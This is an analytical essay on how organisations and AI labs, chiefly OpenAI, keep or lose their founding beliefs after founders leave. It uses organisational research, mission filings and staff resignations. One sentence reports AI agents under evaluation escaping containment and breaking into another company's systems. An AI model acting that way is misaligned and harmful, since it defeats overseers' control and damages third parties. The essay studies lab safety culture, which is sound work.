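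Starting in 1994, interviewers for the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies asked founders of young technology firms in Silicon Valley whether they had started with "an organizational model or blueprint in mind" (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001, *Labor Pains*). They asked each firm's current chief executive a similar question about the present. Two researchers independently coded the answers for what would tie employees to the firm, whom it would hire and how it would coordinate their work. Of the 36 possible combinations, five were both common and internally consistent.

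| Blueprint | What ties people to the firm | Whom it hires | How it coordinates work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | Challenging work | People with long-term potential | Professional standards and autonomy |
| Engineering | Challenging work | People with the skills for a task | Peers and shared culture |
| Commitment | A family-like bond | People who fit the culture | Peers and shared culture |
| Bureaucracy | Challenging work | People with the skills for a role | Formal procedures |
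| Autocracy | Money | People with the skills for a task | Direct supervision |

About 70% of founders had one of these blueprints or something very close to it, most often engineering. An AI lab that recruits the most promising researchers and gives them a lot of freedom would probably count as a star firm. In the 1990s sample, star firms hardly existed outside medical technology and research.

Blueprints changed much more often at firms with a new leader. Among firms where a founder was still chief executive, 57% had kept the original blueprint on all three points, compared with 23% of firms where someone else had taken over. Of the founder-led firms, 12% had changed at least two points, compared with 40% of the others. The typical firm was only about six years old, which means many founders' ideas about how to run a company had not lasted long.

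The researchers' method of measuring change probably exaggerates this contrast. They asked the chief executive for the current blueprint, so at many founder-led firms they compared a founder's memory of the original plan with the same founder's present opinion. At other firms, a new chief executive's answer shows what that person intends, but the staff may still be working much as before. A firm's habits could easily outlast its leader's blueprint, which may partly explain why *Set in Stone* found so much more stability.

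### Who leaves when the blueprint changes

Changing the blueprint seems to drive people away. Across 93 firms, Baron and colleagues related the number of points that had changed to annual staff turnover. They used the square root of turnover because a few firms had very high rates:

√(turnover in %) = 2.594 + 0.660 × (points changed)

Squaring both sides gives a predicted turnover of 6.7% a year at a firm that had kept its blueprint, 10.6% if one point had changed and 20.9% if all three had. (The paper gives a difference of 3.9 percentage points between no change and complete change, but that comes from squaring 3 × 0.660 on its own.) The relationship held after the researchers controlled for the firm's age, size, industry and other factors.

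At the sample's average turnover of 13% a year, 57% of a firm's original staff would still be there after four years, compared with just under 30% if turnover were 26%.

Long-serving employees were probably the most likely to leave. The researchers didn't know who had left, but they knew how long the remaining staff had been there. For each point of the blueprint that had changed, the share of staff with at least five years' service was 4.6 percentage points lower, and the share who had joined in the past six months was 5.1 points higher. This held after they accounted for recent turnover, so it doesn't just reflect a larger number of vacancies. A lab that changed its founders' way of working might therefore lose the people best able to teach it to newcomers.

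A new chief executive also appeared to raise turnover, but most of that effect disappeared once Baron and colleagues controlled for blueprint changes. Staff seem to have left because the firm was changing, so a new leader who kept the founder's approach might not have driven them away. There is weaker evidence that staff minded a change more when the original chief executive made it and stayed on. The researchers suggest that founders make unspoken promises to early employees, who resent it more when the founder breaks them than when a successor does.

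Firms that changed their blueprint were more likely to fail. In *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006) followed 154 of the project's firms until June 2001, by which time 28 had failed. They estimated each firm's hazard of failure, meaning its risk of failing at a given time if it had survived until then. Firms that had changed only their blueprint had 3.3 times the hazard of firms that had neither changed it nor brought in an outside chief executive. Firms that had done both had 3.1 times the hazard, and firms that had only brought in an outsider had 0.9 times, which is no meaningful difference.

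The study gives much better evidence that changing a blueprint is dangerous than that changing a leader is safe. Only 18 firms had an outside chief executive and an unchanged blueprint, and the estimate for them is so imprecise that even a fourfold increase in risk would be consistent with the data.

Among 42 firms that later went public, market value grew about 5% a month more slowly at those that had changed only their blueprint. Over three years, a firm that kept its blueprint would end up worth 5.8 times as much as an otherwise identical firm that changed it. That figure comes from a small group of technology firms during the dot-com boom and crash, so it may not apply elsewhere. Neither kind of change significantly affected a firm's chance of going public.

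If firms that abandon their founders' approach fail more often, culture could look persistent partly because fewer of those firms are left to study. *Set in Stone* found similar persistence among companies that had left the stock market, so this can't fully explain its results. A leading AI lab may also have enough money to survive a change that would have made a start-up fail, so it could abandon its founding beliefs and stay in business.

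### Did the founder leave because the culture had changed?

The effect of a founder's departure is hard to measure because founders don't leave at random. A founder may resign because the culture has already changed. Investors may also force a founder out because they want the company to grow in a different direction, which Knowledge at Wharton's *What Happens to a Business When the Founder Leaves* describes as the most common reason. In both cases, a study could wrongly blame the departure for a change that might have happened anyway. But founders may also be more willing to retire when they think their values are secure, which would make departures look less harmful than they are.

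The Stanford researchers faced a similar problem with blueprints. Baron and colleagues could not tell exactly when a firm had changed its blueprint, so a firm might have changed it to try to stop people from leaving. They thought this unlikely, partly because nobody they interviewed mentioned it. Hannan and colleagues counted only failures after the interviews, so failure could not have caused the blueprint change, but some hidden weakness could still have caused both.

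A founder's early death provides a cleaner test, because it usually has nothing to do with the company's culture. *Founder Turnover and Organizational Change* (2024), by Minjae Kim and J. Daniel Kim, compared American start-ups that had lost a founder this way with similar start-ups that had not. According to Rice Business' *Founder Turnover Can Leave Startups Stranded*, the study covered 33,000 start-ups between 1990 and 2015. It counted a start-up as changed if it moved to another industry or location.

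Start-ups became less likely to change after a founder's death, especially in a recession. The two business schools' accounts disagree on the size of the reduction, which Rice Business puts at about 24% and Knowledge at Wharton at about 50%. Kim and Kim argue that major change takes authority and resources that founders are unusually able to bring together. The effect was weaker when the founder had a lot of experience in the start-up's industry, which suggests that such founders had been holding back change.

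This finding is evidence against the assumption that founders protect the original plan and successors abandon it. A founder may be the only person with enough authority to abandon it. But a company can stay in the same industry and city while changing almost everything it believes, and Kim and Kim's measure would not detect that change. For example, it would show no change at an AI lab that stopped caring about catastrophic risk.

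Losing a founder may also affect who else stays. *The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, also uses premature deaths and finds that founders' departures significantly increase staff turnover. The effect is greater among employees who had worked alongside the founder for longer. It is also greater in older and larger start-ups, although founders might be expected to matter less once a company has managers and procedures. The result seems to conflict with the Stanford finding that a new chief executive had little separate effect on turnover, but many founders are not chief executives, and the Stanford sample may have been too small to detect the effect.

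Early employees matter as well. *Early Joiners and Startup Performance*, by Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues, examines what happened to start-ups after the death of someone who had joined in the first year but was not a founder. Such a death made the company smaller for at least ten years, by about as much as a founder's death did, although a founder's death was more likely to make the company fail. The death of someone who had joined later had only a small, temporary effect. The study measured size, not culture, but it suggests that much of what a start-up gains in its first year depends on early employees as well as founders. Counting only the founders who have left could therefore miss equally important departures.

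Founders' deaths make cause and effect easier to identify, but they are a poor match for most departures from AI labs. A founder who resigns in protest may have quarrelled with the board and told staff that the company has lost its way, and can then start a rival and recruit former colleagues. *Set in Stone* found some evidence that executives take part of a culture with them. When executives from companies with high culture scores went on to run other companies, product quality there tended to improve. A lab's founding beliefs might therefore last longer at the company its founders start next than at the one they left.

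### From teamwork to beliefs about AGI

None of the five values that *Set in Stone* measures is a belief about the future. A lab could keep scoring highly for innovation and teamwork after everyone there had stopped worrying about AGI. Because the overall score is a sum, its executives could talk less about integrity and more about innovation without changing the total. The researchers got similar results when they analysed each value separately, but executives' talk of integrity on an earnings call is poor evidence of their views on whether to delay a dangerous model. The Stanford blueprints are more specific, but they describe how to employ people, not what the company is for.

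The scores also start too late to capture most companies' founding. Among companies with known founding dates, the median age at flotation was nine years. OpenAI reached that age in December 2024, two years after it released ChatGPT. If a founding belief had disappeared by then, the scores would not show the loss, and its replacement would count as the original culture. The researchers repeated the test with companies that had floated within ten years of their founding, and early scores still predicted later ones. This restriction shortens the delay, but the first measurement could still come several years after founding.

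Organisational theory gives a reason to expect a mission to last longer than an organisation's other features. Hannan and colleagues build on a 1984 argument by Michael Hannan and John Freeman that mission is the hardest thing for an organisation to change, followed by its form of authority, its core technology and its marketing. A university can routinely replace its textbooks, but it would struggle to switch from liberal arts to vocational training, because people see the curriculum as central to what the university is. Building AGI may be central to a lab in the same way. Concern about the danger is less likely to be central, because a lab can lose that concern and still be recognisably the same company, with the same staff working on the same models.

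A culture is less likely to last when conditions change quickly. *Set in Stone* cites a study by Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn, who used climate records from 500 to 1900 and found that societies' traditions lasted better where the climate had been similar from one generation to the next. In a variable climate, what had worked for people's parents was less likely to work for them. *Set in Stone* suggests that major technological disruption or new regulation could weaken a company's culture in the same way.

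AI labs have faced much technological disruption, some of which they caused. Rapid progress supports the founders' belief that AGI is feasible, but it can undermine their rules of conduct, because policies such as publishing most research or relying on donations can become impractical within a few years. A culture score can't show whether a lab's leaders dropped such a rule for a good reason or because it was inconvenient.

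## How does an organisation keep its mission statement and change its purpose?

When an organisation's purpose changes, its leaders usually keep stating the old one while their decisions gradually come to serve something else, such as keeping the organisation alive. The usual name for this is mission drift. Sociologists have an older term, goal displacement, for when a means, such as raising money, becomes the end. Culture scores are too coarse to show either, so the best evidence comes from close studies of single organisations.

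### When the organisation becomes the goal

In 1911 the sociologist Robert Michels published a study of Europe's socialist parties, mainly the German Social Democrats. He had been an active member from 1902 to 1907, according to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024). He wanted to explain why a small group of officials ran a party that promised power to ordinary workers.

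*Oligarchy*, a selection from Michels's 1911 book, describes how hard the early labour movement tried to control its leaders. The head of an Italian farm workers' league needed four-fifths of the vote to win office, and could negotiate with employers only with a written mandate signed by every member. Some English trade unions chose delegates by lot. But as these organisations grew, their leaders had to understand law and administration, and members could not supervise work they did not understand, even though the leaders were still formally their employees.

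Officials also came to depend on the movement for a living. The party ran a school in Berlin to train them. Of its 141 students in 1910–11, 52 already worked for the labour movement and 49 got jobs in it straight after the course. The other 40 had to go back to manual work, which Michels noticed such students tended to resent. He also argued that officials who depend on the party for a living will protect it from anything that might destroy it, including the revolution it was supposed to bring about. The revolutionary programme and the democratic rules survived, but the officials took fewer risks for them.

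Michels thought his law applied to every organisation. Jacobin calls it only a tendency, which seems right, since the International Typographical Union, an American printers' union, still had competitive elections in the 1950s. AI labs never promised their staff democracy, but his point about expertise applies to them, because a board that oversees a lab usually has to rely on the lab's managers to explain what a new model can do.

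Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) describes a different way for a purpose to change. Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority in 1933 to build dams, generate electricity and develop a poor region. Its directors said they would work through local institutions, which they called the grass-roots approach. In farming, they handed much of the programme to the states' agricultural colleges, which had close ties to an organisation of mostly better-off farmers. Selznick called this co-optation, meaning that an organisation brings people who could threaten it into its policy-making.

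The bargain gave the Authority powerful local friends, who helped protect its controversial electricity programme. In return, the colleges' allies inside the Authority steered its farm work away from poor tenants and the colleges for Black students, and opposed public ownership of the land around its reservoirs. The Authority kept its dams and its grass-roots slogan, but "the people" of the valley came to mean its best-organised interests. Later scholars have disputed how this happened. *Power Plays*, a reanalysis by Richard Colignon, puts more weight on open conflict and "ruthless domination" in New Deal politics than on gradual absorption.

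### Outliving the cause

Some organisations lose their purpose because events overtake it. Francis Townsend, a Californian doctor, proposed during the Depression that the government pay $200 a month to everyone over 60 who retired and spent the money within the month. His plan attracted a huge following. Then Congress passed the Social Security Act in 1935, the wartime boom ended the Depression, and most members drifted away. In a 1955 article on the movement's decline, Sheldon Messinger found that its leaders still called for the plan but spent more and more of their effort on keeping the organisation going. They sold vitamins and other goods under the Townsend name, and the local clubs filled their evenings with cards and other entertainment.

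Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, known for its March of Dimes appeal, in 1938 to fight polio. It lost that cause in 1955, when a vaccine whose development it had funded proved effective. David Sills, who was studying the foundation's volunteers at the time, reported in *The Volunteers* (1957) that many of them valued its way of working as well as its fight against polio, which suggested that they would follow it to another cause. In 1958 it took up birth defects and arthritis. Its local chapters and its use of small donations to fund medical research continued much as before.

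Both organisations wanted to survive, so that motive can't explain the difference between them. The foundation told its donors that the goal had changed, and the new goal used its existing strengths. Townsend's organisation sold vitamins, which did nothing to advance the pensions he wanted.

In all four cases, a founder was still in or near the top job when the purpose changed. August Bebel, who had helped to found the German party's forerunner in 1869, led the Social Democrats until he died in 1913. Harcourt Morgan, one of the Tennessee Valley Authority's first three directors, had run the University of Tennessee and arranged the bargain with the colleges. Townsend still headed his movement in the 1950s. Basil O'Connor, who had set up the polio foundation with Roosevelt, moved it into work on birth defects. These cases show that an organisation's purpose can change while a founder is still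 there, though four famous cases are not a representative sample.

### A supermarket without its founders

The closest parallel to a lab whose founders have left is The People's Supermarket, a grocery shop in London. It opened in 2010 as a co-operative that would sell local food at fair prices, and all three founders had left within a year. *Doing Good while Making Profit* (De Cuyper, 2016) is a doctoral thesis on the shop, and *Imprinting Beyond the Founding Phase* (De Cuyper, Clarysse and Phillips, 2020) is a later version of the same research. One of the researchers volunteered at the shop about two days a week for a year, and the research also included 24 interviews with founders, staff and members.

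The founders had agreed on an alternative to the big supermarket chains, but not on what mattered most about it. One cared most about changing politics, another about bringing healthy food to the area, and the third about proving that such a shop could succeed on a high street. They called it a "social venture" without defining the term. Their model was a members-only food co-operative in Brooklyn, but they had already opened theirs to non-members to suit British grant-givers, who cared about social inclusion.

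The founding idea attracted people who believed in some version of it, much as Schneider's theory of attraction and selection would predict. Some wanted a stronger local community, some liked the politics of a co-operative, and others wanted to reduce food waste. De Cuyper identifies three steps by which these members kept the founders' imprint going:

1. **Projecting.** Members read their own aims into the shop's purpose.
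2. **Sharing.** They argued for those aims at monthly meetings and while they worked together, until some became common ground.
3. **Contextualising.** They built the agreed aims into the shop's routines through votes, committees and displays.

For example, one member pointed out that a week promoting fair trade was coming up, and others helped to put on films and talks in the basement. A beer committee sampled the products of local breweries and wrote a business case for stocking them. One woman gave the shop £20,000 she had inherited from her mother. None of this required the founders to be there. But because they had left "social" undefined, its meaning depended on who was volunteering that year.

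The 2020 version gives a larger role to the shop's new leaders and to outside pressures. De Cuyper and colleagues call the members' contribution "imprint reinforcement". They found that the venture then took on a second imprint, from above, through processes they call "imprint reforming" and "imprint coupling". This produced a "sedimented" imprint, with later layers on top of the founders'. They conclude that the original imprint persisted but that its function and expression changed.

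The shop's need for money is probably a large part of the reason. A former chairman told the researchers that nobody had wanted to sell things that cause cancer, but that the shop brought in tobacco and alcohol to keep going. Fifteen months after the shop opened, The Independent reported that it had almost 1,200 members, had generated around £1.5 million and now stocked brands such as Heinz. A belief can last because it remains useful, even if it no longer decides what it was meant to decide. At first, the founders' ideals helped decide what the shop stocked. As the need for sales took over some of those decisions, the ideals still attracted volunteers and gave customers a reason not to go to Tesco.

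The same could happen at an AI lab. Fear of AGI might at first determine whether the lab releases a model. Later it might mostly help the lab recruit researchers and reassure governments, even if employees were sincere about it throughout.

The comparison has limits. The supermarket's members were mostly unpaid, had votes and faced few formal procedures for hiring or training, which gave them unusual power over its culture. A lab's managers choose its recruits and set their pay, though they have some reason to listen to the best AI researchers, who can easily find work at a rival. The researcher also arrived at the supermarket more than two and a half years after its founders had left, so the account of its early days relies on documents and memories.

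### How exceptions become the standard

The shop's members knew that selling tobacco was a compromise. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for cases where people stop seeing the compromise. She developed the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the 1986 space shuttle disaster.

The cause was a rubber seal, or O-ring, in a joint of one of the booster rockets. The design assumed that hot gas would not erode these seals. When engineers found erosion after early flights, they studied it, decided that there was still a margin of safety, and accepted the damage. The shuttle kept returning safely, which seemed to prove them right, and they could compare each new case of damage with the last one they had accepted instead of with the original design. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters,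 argued that the seals might fail in the freezing weather. By then the burden of proof had reversed, and the engineers could not show that the launch was unsafe.

Vaughan found that managers had followed the procedures and believed the shuttle was safe to fly. She rejected the popular explanation that they had knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule.

The 24 safe shuttle flights before this one were weak evidence that it would be safe too. If every flight had a 4% chance of disaster, which nobody at NASA would have accepted, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been 0.96²⁴, or about 38%. The evidence was even weaker because every earlier launch had been in warmer weather. AI developers have a similar problem when they treat the safe release of one model as evidence about the next, more capable one.

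The argument that AI labs are going the same way comes from Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, published in September 2026. They compare the Challenger disaster with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019, and find the same four mechanisms at work in AI:

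- **Production pressure.** Labs compete with one another, and the United States competes with China, so whoever argues for delay has to win the argument.
- **False assurance from prior success.** Each release that passes its tests and causes no catastrophe makes it harder to demand stricter tests for the next.
- **Structural secrecy.** Safety teams, product teams and executives work separately, so a warning may never reach the person who could act on it. At Three Mile Island, operators had got used to fixing small faults informally, without reporting them.
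- **Erosion of independent oversight.** Labs write, run and enforce their own safety policies. Boeing's employees likewise did much of the certification work that the American aviation regulator was meant to oversee.

If Barkett and colleagues are right, a lab's staff can complete every step of a safety process and still drift, because they agree to each exception as part of that process. The paper's most worrying recent example is from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their containment and broke into another company's live systems.

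The evidence that labs are drifting is much weaker than the explanation of how they could. Barkett and colleagues chose three disasters because investigators had documented them well, and they acknowledge that such cases can't show how often drift ends in failure. They also accept that safety researchers' resignations and rewritten safety policies are consistent with a lab learning under difficult conditions, and that people in AI talk far more about these risks than people at NASA or Boeing did.

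Drift is also harder to see at an AI lab than it was at NASA. NASA's engineers had a written design specifying what the seals should do. AI has no mature safety standard, so whatever the leading labs do tends to become the standard. A founder's early promises may be the closest thing to a fixed baseline for measuring how far a lab has moved.

### What makes drift more likely

These cases suggest four conditions that make drift more likely. The first is a vague goal. Nobody at the supermarket could prove that tobacco had no place in a "social venture", and almost any policy can claim to be "grass-roots". A lab's promise to benefit humanity is similarly vague, but an outsider could at least see whether OpenAI kept its promise to stop competing with a rival close to AGI.

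An organisation's purpose can also change because it depends on new backers. The Tennessee Valley Authority needed political allies and the supermarket needed grants, and each changed whom it served to get them. Backers can cause this without opposing the mission if they care about some parts of it more than others, because the organisation gradually neglects the parts they don't fund. An investor in an AI lab has obvious reasons to support the belief that AGI is feasible, and weaker reasons to support a delay. Legal restrictions may limit what investors can demand, but the lab still needs money.

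Rapid hiring speeds up normalisation, because a recruit who arrives after the tenth exception learns the exception as the rule. In the invented lab from the earlier calculation, which grew by 50% a year while 15% of its staff left annually, only 18% of employees after three years would have been there long enough to remember its earlier practices.

The last condition is a measure of success that has little to do with the mission. Party officials could count members and money, and NASA could count launches. An AI lab can count users, revenue and benchmark scores, but it cannot count the catastrophes it has avoided. Managers who promote people for measurable results will tend to fill senior posts with people who are good at producing them, even if everyone still believes in the mission.

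This list comes from organisations that scholars studied because they had changed. Many others must have had vague goals and demanding backers without drifting, so the conditions are better thought of as risk factors than causes. A broad goal can even help. The polio foundation could move to birth defects partly because its volunteers had never thought it was only about polio.

### Telling adaptation from drift

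An organisation that never changed its mission would sometimes do harm. If the polio foundation had closed in 1955, it would have scattered a network of experienced volunteers who could still do some good. The Tennessee Valley Authority's defenders could say that without its bargain with the colleges there might have been no cheap electricity. The supermarket's chairman could say that the shop can't reduce food waste if it goes bankrupt.

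The argument from survival can justify almost anything. An organisation can do good only while it exists, so each concession that keeps it going seems to serve the mission, and there is no obvious place to stop. Anthropic's founders reasoned similarly when they decided that a safety-minded lab has to build the most capable models. They may have been right, but people who rely on this argument should be able to say in advance which compromises they would refuse even if it meant closing or falling behind.

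Barkett and colleagues suggest a test that outsiders can apply to a lab's safety policies over several revisions. Changes should follow new information about safety if the lab is learning, and competitive events, such as a rival's release, if it is normalising deviance. The test is a good start, but these causes are hard to separate because a rival's release also provides information about safety. Barkett and colleagues also expect a lab that is learning to qualify or strengthen its thresholds, which would count every relaxation against it. But relaxing precautions can be reasonable, as it was when OpenAI's early fears about GPT-2 turned out to be exaggerated.

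The direction of a long series of revisions to a lab's beliefs is more informative than any single revision. People who follow the evidence should get some unwelcome surprises, and some of their revisions should lose them money or delay their work. If new evidence were equally likely to favour caution or speed, the chance that ten revisions would all favour speed would be 1 in 1,024. The real chance is higher, because a lab may have started out too cautious and because successive revisions often respond to the same discovery. Still, if every revision made it easier to release the next model, the lab would need to explain why.

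It also matters whether the leaders admit they have changed course. Donors to the polio foundation who didn't care about birth defects could stop giving. When an organisation keeps the old words for a new purpose, its supporters can't make that choice, and its staff may not notice that there was a choice to make.

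## What happened to OpenAI's founding beliefs as most of its founders left?

Most of OpenAI's eleven founders have left, but Altman and Brockman still run it, so its history shows only what happens after a partial departure. Its leaders believe in AGI at least as firmly as the founders did in 2015, and by late 2026 they were describing the danger in much stronger terms. The founders' rules of conduct held up less well. OpenAI retreated from openness in 2018 and created a for-profit arm in 2019, while its most influential founders other than Musk were still there. It is harder to judge how seriously OpenAI has treated the danger in practice, because it broke up several safety teams but also paused training of its most capable models twice in 2026.

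### Who left and who stayed

Six of the eleven founders had left by the end of 2018, before OpenAI sold any product. Musk resigned from the board in February 2018. In announcing his departure, OpenAI mentioned a possible conflict of interest with his car company, Tesla, which was developing its own AI. OpenAI now describes a failed bid for control. The other five were less prominent founding members. One of them, Andrej Karpathy, later came back for a year.

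Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman, who both left in 2024, had much more influence over what OpenAI built. Sutskever, the chief scientist, had voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and then changed his mind. He left the following May and started Safe Superintelligence, though he wrote in his farewell message that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI safely. Schulman moved to Anthropic in August. He said he wanted to concentrate on alignment, the problem of making AI behave as its developers intend, and that he was not leaving because OpenAI had failed to support such work. In September, three founders remained: Altman, Brockman and a researcher, Wojciech Zaremba (Hetzner, 2024, *Sam Altman says it’s relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI teams*). In December 2026, Altman was still chief executive and Brockman president.

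Many of the departures that most worried outsiders were not of founders.

| Who | Work at OpenAI | Left | Reason or circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark and others | Research and policy | By 2021 | Founded Anthropic |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance research | April 2024 | Thought OpenAI was unready for AGI |
| Jan Leike | Co-head of the Superalignment team | May 2024 | Said safety had come second to products |
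| Mira Murati | Chief technology officer | September 2024 | Wanted time for her own exploration |
| Miles Brundage | Adviser on readiness for AGI | October 2024 | Wanted more freedom to publish |
| Johannes Heidecke | Head of safety systems | July 2026 | Left as OpenAI merged safety and research |
| David Robinson | Transparency work on the safety team | October 2026 | Thought OpenAI was not careful enough |

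According to Obsolete's *End of an Era*, a journalist's account of Brundage's resignation, the group that left to found Anthropic had reportedly tried to push Altman out over safety. Anthropic disputes this. Dario Amodei, one of that group, had joined OpenAI within its first year. Choi and colleagues found that losing such an early employee can shrink a start-up about as much as losing a founder.

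Altman described the three senior departures of September 2024, including Murati's, as amicable and uncoordinated. He told staff that leading OpenAI's teams was "relentless" and "all-consuming", and that "we are not a normal company". Exhaustion is a believable reason for some of these exits. *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, lists at least eleven more senior departures between April and July 2026. They included Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products and left because of her health. Brad Lightcap, who had built up the business side over eight years, left in August to "start something new", according to Open Magazine's *Meet Brad Lightcap* (2026). Neither exit is evidence of a quarrel about AGI, so they should not be grouped with the departures of safety researchers.

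### The mission in OpenAI's tax filings

American charities must describe their mission in an annual tax return, which the tax authority can use to judge whether they still deserve their tax exemption. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares OpenAI's descriptions from 2016 to 2024.

| Tax year | Aim | Safety | Money and sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–17 | Advance "digital intelligence" to benefit humanity as a whole | Help the world build safe AI | No need for financial return; benefits spread widely and evenly; plans shared openly |
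| 2018–19 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Open sharing of plans removed |
| 2020 | "As a whole" removed | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 2021 | Build "general-purpose artificial intelligence" that benefits humanity | Develop and responsibly deploy safe AI itself | Unchanged |
| 2022–23 | Build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity" | Unchanged apart from the added "safely" | Unchanged |
| 2024 | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | None | None |

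The last change attracted the most attention. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that OpenAI had removed the word "safely", which she said had been in every earlier filing. The word was in only two of them, but all of them mentioned safe AI, so she was right that the 2024 description was the first without any reference to safety. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University who noticed the change first, thinks it signals that OpenAI now puts profit ahead of safety. He also argues that people will find it hard to hold OpenAI's boards accountable for a goal missing from the mission.

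OpenAI responded that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal", and that it still planned to pursue the mission mainly by trying to build safe AGI. The history partly supports this. The 2024 sentence comes almost word for word from the 2018 Charter, which OpenAI wrote when Sutskever, Schulman and Dario Amodei were all there. So the filing is poor evidence that OpenAI's leaders suddenly stopped caring about safety in 2024. However, the Charter surrounded that sentence with commitments about safety and competition, which the tax filing omits.

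The five founding beliefs fared differently in these filings. The belief that AGI is feasible became more explicit, as OpenAI went from advancing "digital intelligence" to building general-purpose AI and finally used the term AGI. No version gave a date for AGI. Only the word "safe" implied any danger. The promise to spread the benefits evenly was still in the filing for 2023, but the next filing replaced it with the vaguer "all of humanity", which allows some people to get far more than others.

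The most misleading line was about OpenAI's conduct, which the filing for 2023 still described as unconstrained by a need for financial return. Four years earlier, OpenAI had created a for-profit arm and begun raising money from investors who expected a return. The non-profit could argue that the description applied only to itself, but the change of structure was a better guide to what OpenAI was doing than the unchanged words.

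### Whether the Charter still binds OpenAI

OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a careful rival has faded. Altman left it out of his 2026 principles, and OpenAI has made no public decision that tested it. Altman expects AGI soon and Brockman thinks it is already here, so by their own estimates the promise's two-year trigger may have already passed.

Anthropic is the obvious candidate for the "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that OpenAI promised to help, and OpenAI still competes with it. OpenAI could reasonably reply that the promise covered only a rival that came close to AGI first, and that neither company has a clear lead. But if Brockman is right that AGI has arrived, the race the promise was meant to prevent has already happened.

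### What people inside OpenAI believed

While Sutskever was chief scientist, some of OpenAI's staff treated AGI almost as a religious event. He urged colleagues to "feel the AGI", and in 2023 he told his researchers, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI". He expected governments to want AGI so badly that its builders would need protection. Hetzner and Ivanova (2025), in *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*, took the bunker story from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, which draws on interviews with some 90 current and former employees. A researcher who was present told Hao that "a group of people", Sutskever among them, believed AGI would bring about "a rapture". The remark suggests that others at OpenAI found this belief strange even while Sutskever, its leading advocate, ran the research.

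Leike, who led the Superalignment team with Sutskever, left the same month and did criticise the company. He wrote that building machines smarter than people was inherently dangerous and that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman publicly agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Kokotajlo said that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained in August 2024. He described the departures as people "individually giving up", not a coordinated exit. He thought OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and unprepared for it. He also said its communications staff and lobbyists had gained influence over which research on the risks it could publish. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and welcomed rigorous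 debate about the risks.

By a rough estimate from Kokotajlo's figures, hiring reduced the AGI safety group's share of OpenAI's staff slightly more than resignations did. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023 and 1,700 by October 2024, according to Obsolete. If 30 of the 770 worked on AGI safety, they were 3.9% of the staff. Growth alone would have reduced their share to 1.8%, while losing 14 of them without any growth would have reduced it to 2.1%. With both changes, the share fell to 0.9%. Kokotajlo was recalling numbers and did not count any new recruits to the field, and the estimate leaves out people who worked on the safety of existing products.

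Brundage's account is much kinder to OpenAI. When he left, he wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world wasn't either. But he did not think OpenAI's leaders would disagree, and he said that being unready now was different from being on course to be unready when it mattered. He called OpenAI an exciting place to work and was pleased that it was investing more in safety culture. His main complaint was that its limits on what he could publish had become too strict for him, although he thought some limits were reasonable. Obsolete suggests that he may have been tactful because harsh criticism might have discouraged careful people from joining. That is possible but can't be checked, and the same reasoning would turn any favourable account into evidence against the company.

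Few of his earlier colleagues remained at OpenAI when he left. Of the 29 OpenAI authors on four papers he co-wrote in 2019 and 2020, five were still there, though some people may be counted more than once. That means roughly 30% left each year, more than twice the 13% average at the Silicon Valley firms that Baron and colleagues studied. At 13%, about half of the authors would have stayed.

Robinson resigned two years later and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic in October 2026. According to Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (2026), he described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working and trying to make good choices. But he criticized how they worked, writing that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and does not take enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next". He recommended the methods of nuclear power stations,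 where operators plan slowly and add layers of backup so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. Rzeczpospolita's *Kultura firmy jest zepsuta* (2026) reports that he also called the company's culture broken.

OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

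Robinson's disagreement with Altman is partly about a founding belief. Altman's policy of releasing models step by step is a form of trial and error, which works well if errors are small enough to correct. The 2018 Charter expresses concern about a late stage of development when errors might be too large to correct. Robinson thinks OpenAI is now at that stage, though he may be wrong about the timing.

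Evidence from people who stayed suggests that concern was greater than the resignations alone indicate. In July 2026 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed a statement warning of a "real risk" that AI would accelerate beyond their ability to understand or control it. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow it deliberately. The statement had 1,134 signatures in late July (Stan, 2026), and its website later listed 1,171 (Pacing the Frontier, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist, signed it, as did Schulman, as chief scientist of Thinking Machines.

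Pachocki joined OpenAI in 2017, which makes him close to what Schein called a hybrid, a successor who grew up in the organisation. His signature is better evidence that a belief survived than a line in a mission statement, because he signed alongside employees of rival companies. The total number of signatures is weaker evidence about OpenAI as a whole, because it covers several large companies and people who worry about AI were more likely to sign.

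### What OpenAI did with its safety teams

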